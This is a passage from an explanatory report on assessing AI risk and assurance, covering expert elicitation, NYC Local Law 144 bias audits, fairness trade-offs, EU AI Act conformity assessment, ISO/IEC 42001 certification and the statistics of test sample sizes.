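Defenders of the matrix can reply that Cox's test assumes someone knows the true probability and loss, and a team that knew them would not need a matrix. Many harms from AI also have no agreed unit of measurement. The UK toolkit classes effects on public trust and staff morale as non-quantifiable, and advises teams to consult experts and stakeholders to reach a sensible score. In those cases nobody can prove that the ranking is wrong, but the product of the two scores has no clear meaning either. A matrix can still help a group notice disagreements and record why it rated a harm as it did. It is a poor basis for deciding between two risks with similar scores, or for dividing a budget.

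When a team can state a probability and a loss, it should keep those figures and compare them directly. The UK toolkit lists past records, tests of the model, trials with users, and expert judgement as sources for the probability. For a new system, the team often has to rely mostly on expert judgement.

### Asking experts for numbers, and checking the experts

Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for getting numerical estimates from specialists while limiting common errors, such as overconfidence and deference to the most senior person in the room. Experts give a range as well as a best estimate to show how unsure they are. These numerical estimates address Cox's complaint about wide categories, but they do not by themselves show that the experts estimate accurately.

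Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed his "classical model" at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts. Analysts ask each expert calibration questions from the expert's own field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall into the lowest interval, 45% into each of the middle two, and 5% into the highest.

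Analysts then measure how far the expert's record departs from this pattern. If *N* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell into interval *i*, and *pᵢ* the expected share, they calculate

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. (They use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability is the calibration score.

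Two hypothetical experts each answer ten questions about earlier benefits systems. For Expert A, the numbers of true answers in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The formula gives 0.89 and a calibration score of about 0.83. For Expert B, the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers lay outside ranges that should have contained nine of them. The formula gives 15.0 and a score of about 0.002. Expert B may know a great deal about benefits but is badly overconfident.

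Weighting experts by calibration alone would reward those who gave uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the result as the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero, so with a cut-off of 0.05, Expert B's estimates would not count.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They used some of each study's calibration questions to set each expert's weight and the rest to test the combined forecasts. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines calibration with information. The gain came from narrower ranges, and the simple average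 was better calibrated on the test questions. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence therefore has a reasonable case for equal weights.

The IDEA protocol relies more on discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain how to run it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert first looks into the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For quantities other than probabilities, the expert also states how likely the range is to contain the true value. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts compare their evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with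 the group, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 participants in eight groups to forecast 14 physical and biological outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. When compared with the actual outcomes, the pooled group estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved the estimates further.

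This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most scoring questionnaires, because researchers compared the forecasts with what happened. It is hard to apply to AI, though, because the reef scientists were forecasting quantities that people had measured for years. An expert who does well on questions about past fraud rates may do no better than anyone else on a kind of fraud that a new AI system makes possible, and for the rarest harms there may be no outcome to check the estimate against. Experts can estimate how many eligible applicants a tool will refuse, but they cannot settle how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in exchange for faster payments.

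### From AI test results to a probability of harm

Researchers have begun to combine these methods with tests of AI models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. They broke each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting damage.

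To connect these factors with test results, the researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of cybersecurity tasks on which developers score AI models. Human experts in a Delphi study, which collects estimates in repeated rounds, judged what a given score would mean for a real attacker. The researchers also generated estimates by using language models as simulated experts. A computer then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from its range and combined the values, which produced a range for the total risk.

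The approach makes each assumption explicit, so a critic can dispute one number without rejecting the whole assessment. Its weakest step is estimating an attacker's success from a test score, which still relies on judgement. Using language models to simulate experts does not solve this problem, because similar models may make the same errors.

Multiplying uncertain factors also quickly widens the range of the result. Suppose experts estimate the number of attackers, the attacks each will attempt in a year and the chance that an attack succeeds. Their central estimates imply 0.05 successful attacks a year, or about a 5% chance of at least one. If each factor could plausibly be three times higher or lower, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for that probability runs from about 0.7% to 28%. If the experts have all erred in the same direction, the true figure could lie well outside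 that range.

This range covers likelihood scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the UK toolkit's scale. If a team entered only the central estimate, it would record a 1, "rare", and anyone who later combined the assessment with other evidence could not tell that the experts had also considered a one-in-four probability plausible.

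## What does a bias audit measure?

The main figure in a bias audit usually comes from counting an AI system's decisions about different groups of people, so it depends less on opinion than a risk score does. Someone still has to choose which decisions to count and how to compare them. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much those choices matter, because it required employers to use one calculation and publish the results.

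### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) applies to automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

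The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The employer is responsible for the audit, although the company that sells the tool may arrange it. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the seller. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

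### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get that group's impact ratio.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 120 of the men and 63 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

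The 80% level used in US employment tests comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines. Agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool in the example would have had to pass nine more women to reach 0.8. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio just above or below 0.8 therefore does not settle whether there was unlawful discrimination.

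Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against unintended disadvantage.

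Some tools give applicants a score instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

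The ratio also doesn't show why groups fare differently. A tool that ignores names and sex could still have a ratio of 0.70 if it rewards a qualification that a larger share of male applicants hold. Testers can submit the same application under different names to find out whether the name changes the decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports both measures because they measure different things.

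### Why small groups give unreliable ratios

The department's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. White men have the highest selection rate of any combined group, at 52.2%. The tool selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a rate of 41.2% and a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.68.

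Chance alone could easily produce the result. If the tool's underlying selection rate for these women were also 52.2%, the impact ratio for a group of 17 would still fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. For a group of 170, this would happen about 0.3% of the time.

A small group with the highest rate can also distort every other group's ratio. In the department's second example, two groups tie for the highest rate, and one of them has four members, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had also scored above it, the highest rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

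The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. In the first example, they could leave out the ratios for three of the 14 combined groups. This avoids misleading numbers, but people in those groups learn little about whether the tool disadvantages them. Combining several years of data would help more, if the tool has not changed much.

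### How two fair definitions can conflict

The impact ratio does not account for who is qualified. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes an objection that the audit therefore treats any difference between groups in scores or categories as bias. An employer might prefer a definition of bias based on errors, but there are several, and they can conflict.

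Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. The share who are qualified, called the base rate, is 60% in Group A and 30% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 12 | 6 |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 80% | 80% |
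| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 30% | 9% |

The tool looks fair to an employer who wants a pass to mean the same thing for both groups, since 80% of the people it passes in each group are qualified. But someone who thinks equally unqualified people should have equal chances would object that unqualified people in Group A are about three and a half times as likely to pass as those in Group B. Passing 21 unqualified people from Group B instead of six would remove that difference. But then only 24 of the 45 people passed from Group B, or 53%, would be qualified, and employers would have reason to trust a pass from that group less.

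Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this conflict follows from arithmetic. Her subject was tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the same equation applies to hiring. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of those passed who are qualified, and *t* the share of qualified people who pass, then the share of unqualified people who pass is

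*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

For Group A this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for Group B it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.09. If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the results must differ too, unless the tool passes no unqualified people.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that estimate probabilities. It considers three conditions: a given score means the same probability of being qualified in each group, qualified people have the same average score in each group, and so do unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

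A tool that made no mistakes would also fail the four-fifths rule, because it would pass 60 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.5. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on where the base rates come from. If "qualified" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, and those managers were prejudiced, the base rates used in the audit reflect that prejudice. Even a mathematical proof that a small neural network satisfies one definition of fairness cannot show that the definition is the right one.

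### Where judgement enters the number

Most of the judgement in an impact ratio comes before the calculation, when people decide which tools, groups and data to include.

Employers first decide whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rule, it does if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. One commenter on the draft asked about a candidate score based 90% on interview ratings and 10% on machine learning. A tool used this way would seem to be exempt from the audit, as would one that counted for exactly half of the score. The law also excludes tools that invite people to apply, even though they affect who applies.

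The law limits the groups to categories of sex, race and ethnicity. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, although employers can discriminate on those grounds too. Adding them would require more sensitive data, and many of the resulting groups would be small.

Auditors have the most discretion in choosing the data. Audits normally use records of real applicants, and an auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.60. At the other employers together, it passes 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The combined ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can publish it because it contributed its own records.

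If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for test data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the law to illustrate the wider problem of regulators leaving auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

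Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race. The city does not let auditors guess the missing answers, so they leave these people out and report how many there were. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 20 of 100 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If everyone in the third group were a woman, it would be 0.65. If they were all men, men would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.78. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, but the published one doesn't show how wide the range is. Gerchick and colleagues examined the possible effects of missing data in real audits and found that the tools could often be breaching the four-fifths rule.

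### How the law has worked

Few employers have published audits. For Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and recorded what the search would be like for a job applicant. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concluded in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

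The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell these cases from a failure to publish. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

It also makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8, while 20% had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. The tools may mostly treat groups alike, but the published audits may also show better results than the unpublished ones, because an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

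Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it difficult to follow a tool over time.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The city relied on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff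 found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Some of these might not hold up if legally challenged, but the gap is too large for a few borderline decisions to explain. According to the comptroller, department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could help it check employers' claims that the law does not cover them, which it cannot do by reading published audits.

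The law is still in force in 2026, and the department has more capacity to enforce it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notices about AI, according to a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026).

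### Is a narrow metric worth requiring?

Much of the evidence against Local Law 144 exists because the law prescribed a formula. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits because the audits reported the same quantities, and the comptroller could check the department's reviews against fixed requirements. If each employer had chosen its own measure of fairness, outsiders would have had much less to compare.

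The impact ratio is also practical because it requires only the number of people in each group and the number selected. Measures based on errors also require the employer to know which rejected applicants were qualified. Software can easily calculate the ratio. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool their company built to do this, but they also found problems with the law's metrics and data.

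Another argument is that human recruiters may be worse than the tools. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* describes recruiters scanning a CV for ten seconds and rejecting it on instinct, without recording a reason. Nobody can audit that reasoning, but employers could still calculate impact ratios for human decisions, which would make the tool's ratio more useful. A ratio of 0.85 is an improvement if the recruiters it replaced had a ratio of 0.70, but a decline if they had 0.95. Local Law 144 does not require this comparison.

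The main argument against a narrow metric is that people treat it as a judgment of the whole tool. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias, which no impact ratio can show. A company can also choose the data or the version of a model that produces the most favorable figure. A tool that looks acceptable alone may still contribute to an unfair process when other tools and human interviewers make further selections.

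On balance, the metric is worth requiring as a first check. Most of the problems in New York came from the rules on coverage and data and from weak enforcement, and a more sophisticated formula would not have solved them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally, using a standard format and keeping old results. Employers can go further without waiting for the law to change. They can calculate the ratio for their own applicants at the cut-off they use, and show how much missing data could change it. If the ratio is low, they need to find out which requirement causes the gap and whether the job needs it.

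## What do compliance audits, conformity assessments and certificates establish?

New York City gave its auditors a formula, but most rules for AI systems instead require a company to manage risks, keep records or arrange suitable human oversight. Compliance audits against such rules leave more to the auditor's judgement.

Suppose an employer's policy requires a recruiter to review every CV its screening tool rejects. An auditor can take a batch of rejected CVs, check who opened each one and for how long, and ask the recruiters how they decide. If a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes, or three seconds each, the employer may have followed the letter of its policy, but the auditor has to judge whether that counts as a review.

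A compliance audit's conclusion applies only to the rules the auditor checked and the period the records came from. Conformity assessments and certificates have similar limits. Their worth depends on who wrote the requirements, who assessed compliance with them, and whether anyone checked the assessor.

### From requirement to certificate

Lawmakers usually write requirements in general terms. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Standards bodies then write more specific rules. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name (a "provider") can gain a presumption of conformity by following the standard. Authorities then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

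The table compares this chain with the one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that organisations adopt voluntarily.

| Step | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | EU lawmakers set it | The organisation adopts it, often because customers ask |
| Standard | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write it at the Commission's request | ISO and IEC write it |
| Assessment | The provider or an outside "notified body" carries it out | A certification body carries it out |
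| Result | The provider signs a declaration, and any notified body issues a certificate | The certification body issues a certificate |
| Check on the assessor | A national authority designates notified bodies | A national accreditation body assesses certification bodies |

The US accreditation body ANAB accredited the audit firm Schellman, which says it was the first to gain ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation covers Schellman's competence and procedures, and does not mean that ANAB has examined the AI systems of Schellman's clients. Firms without accreditation can also issue certificates, so a buyer should check who, if anyone, accredited the issuer.

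### How the EU procedure works

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as biometrics, education or hiring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

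The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses the tool's conformity through internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Act's text on conformity assessment. No notified body or other outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

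Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are rules the Commission can issue. Otherwise they need a notified body. They can choose any notified body, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, in which case a public authority does the assessment.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can access the training and test data and demand further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed.

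Outside assessment is a much stronger check than internal control. The provider's staff know the system better, but they have more reason to interpret a vague requirement generously because their employer wants to sell the system. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

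For products already regulated under other laws, the AI requirements become part of the existing product assessment. The maker of a medical device with an AI safety component, for example, follows the procedure in medical device law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that including AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer can do this for a high-risk AI system only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies already working under these product laws can assess the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

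### The technical file and changes to the system

Much of the assessment depends on the technical file. For the CV tool, the file would describe the intended use, how the team built the tool, where the training CVs came from, the test methods and results, the arrangements for human oversight, and the plan for monitoring it in use. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

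The provider keeps the file for the authorities and does not have to publish it, so a rejected applicant cannot read the evidence. Canadian departments, by contrast, must publish their impact assessments.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider began using its CV tool to score video interviews, the tool would probably need a new assessment.

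Systems that keep learning in use don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file. For instance, the provider might state that the tool will adjust its weights using recruiters' decisions and give the limits within which its performance may change. This exemption is practical because a new assessment after every update would be unworkable, but it also means that a provider that describes its planned changes broadly will need fewer new assessments.

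### Dates and standards in late 2026

These assessments are not yet compulsory, so there is little evidence yet of how well internal control works under the Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems such as the CV tool were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

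Late standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

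EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's quality management system. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, the standard turns this article into auditable controls on governance, documentation and the system's lifecycle. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to organise its work properly, but not to have a sufficiently accurate tool or suitable training data.

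Without harmonised standards or common specifications for the system itself, a biometric provider has to use a notified body. The CV tool's provider still uses internal control, so it would decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and then judge whether its own tool reaches it.

The standards committees will therefore have considerable influence over how much error or oversight is acceptable. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is relevant to Stirling's argument that the affected public should help decide what is acceptable.

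### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which the organisation controls its work on AI. A certificate under the standard states that this system meets the requirements within a defined scope, which may be one department or product line.

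The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified companies could sell CV-screening tools that wrongly reject 2% and 12% of suitable applicants, respectively. A buyer could learn from the certificates that each company has a system for managing such errors, but not which tool makes fewer.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the Act. Certified companies may be able to reuse much of their documentation, but they still have to meet the Act's requirements.

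### What auditors sample

Certification bodies follow a general standard for auditing management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Auditors first review the organisation's documents and then check whether its staff do what the documents describe. They return at least once a year for a smaller audit and repeat the full audit every three years.

Auditors cannot read every record, so they take samples. They might select a few AI projects and look at the risk assessments, approvals, staff training records and complaints for each, then interview the people involved. If the organisation has many offices, they may visit only some of them.

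An auditor who checks a larger sample is less likely to miss a problem. Suppose a company changed its CV tool 200 times in a year, and 20 of those changes went live without the approval its rules require. An auditor who picks ten change records at random has a 34% chance of finding none of the 20. With 30 records, the chance falls to about 3%. Auditors often use their judgement instead of picking at random, which can work better if they know where problems tend to occur, but then nobody can calculate the chance of a miss. A sample that the company selects is much weaker evidence.

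Auditors also need enough time and technical knowledge to recognise problems. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, according to ISO (2025). These cover auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, the use of outside experts, audit length, and sampling across several sites. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers. It appeared about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate it. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), from the UK's national standards body, links the specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market.

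The supply of outside assessors is a wider concern. The UK government acknowledged in its September 2025 roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the country's assurance market and face "numerous barriers to success". It also estimated that the whole market's gross value added (its output minus the cost of bought-in inputs) could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK overcomes barriers to wider AI adoption, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of the assurance.

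### Is evidence about process worth having?

Critics of process-based assurance say that a company can follow every procedure and still sell a harmful product. The provider of a CV tool with an impact ratio of 0.70 for women could record the result, discuss it at the required meeting and decide to accept it. An auditor checking the procedure might find nothing wrong, but the tool would still disadvantage women. Documents are also easier to improve for an auditor's visit than test results are, and preparing them may leave staff less time to find faults in the tool.

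A test result applies to a particular version of a system and a particular set of cases, so testing cannot cover versions that don't exist yet or harms that nobody has imagined. When a system that screens applicants causes such a harm, the applicants depend on someone at the company who reads complaints, can find out which version rejected them, and has the authority to withdraw that version. Before anything goes wrong, an auditor can check this by asking the company to trace an old rejection or rehearse a withdrawal.

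This is a good reason to audit a company's ability to respond to problems, but a provider should still measure what it can before launch, including the tool's error rate and impact ratio. The reply also holds only if the procedures work. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly companies find and fix faults before and after certification. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would be less convincing, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

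Auditors can narrow the gap by sampling outcomes as well as documents. If a company's rule is to fix serious errors within 30 days, the auditor can check that the rule exists and also count how many serious errors the company fixed in time.

### Adding repeated tests to an accountants' examination

A US offering announced in October 2026 combines evidence about a company's controls with tests of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The accountants' body AICPA developed it with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

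*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. A "Type 2" report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that includes technical tests. Fieldguide (2026), a software company that holds the AIUC-1 certificate, says these tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and take place at least every quarter. For example, a tester might try to trick a customer-service agent into revealing someone else's order.

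Repeating the tests improves on an annual audit, because a company may replace the model behind an agent soon after the auditor leaves. Quarterly tests could still leave a fault undetected for up to three months.

The main weakness is that AIUC authorises the auditors for its own standard and also runs the technical tests. According to an auditor's account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff also look for gaps before the assessment and help the client to fix them. This help may make the agents safer, but it gives AIUC a stake in the result. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, audit the company and accredit the auditor.

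A buyer can also learn little from the number of scenarios without knowing how many the agent failed. Before relying on the certificate, a buyer should ask for the failure rate, the date and version of the last test, and a list of the company's agents it covered.

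## What can performance tests show, and how many are needed?

A failure rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. An AI agent that passes 10 out of 10 tests has the same failure rate, zero, as one that passes 10,000 out of 10,000, but only the second result is good evidence that failures are rare. Testers can calculate how much a given number of trials shows if the trials resemble real use and the score measures the right thing.

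### The steps of a test

Suppose the department with the housing benefit tool wants to know how often the tool wrongly approves claims. The property is that the tool approves only claims that qualify. The metric is the share of its approvals that experienced officers judge wrong, and the department sets a threshold of 5% before the test. The sample is 2,000 approvals picked at random from a trial run. The officers find 80 mistakes, or 4%.

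Another 2,000 claims would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the last step is to state the uncertainty. Testers usually do this with a 95% confidence interval. If *f* is the share of failures among *n* independent cases, the interval is approximately

*f* ± 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

The interval here runs from 3.1% to 4.9%, entirely below 5%, so the tool passes. If the officers had checked only 500 claims and found 20 mistakes, the rate would still have been 4%, but the interval would have run from about 2.3% to 5.7% and the result would have been inconclusive. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases.

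The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for officers misjudging claims or a trial run that left out the busiest month.

The formula also assumes that each case adds separate information. Suppose the 2,000 claims were five monthly claims from each of 400 households. If the tool misreads a family's irregular income in January, it will probably do so again in February. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 2,000 claims provide only as much information as about 667 independent ones. The interval widens to between 2.5% and 5.5%, and the department can no longer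 be confident that the tool meets its threshold.

Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for such tests, draws on economists' work on when to adjust for this kind of grouping.

### What a test with no failures shows

The interval formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives a range from 0% to 0%. Testers can instead calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a test with no failures would be too unlikely.

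If a tool fails on each trial with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the tester treats anything with less than a 5% chance as too surprising. The highest failure rate that is still plausible then satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

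After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the housing benefit tool approves 100,000 claims a year, up to 300 of them could still be wrong. A tool that fails on exactly one in 1,000 claims on average would get through 1,000 trials without a failure 37% of the time, so the test does not show that the failure rate is lower than that.

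The rule also works in reverse, to find the number of trials needed for a target.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

If one failure occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester with a target of one in a million would need about 4.7 million trials with no more than one failure. If the developer then fixes the fault, the old trials may no longer apply to the changed tool.

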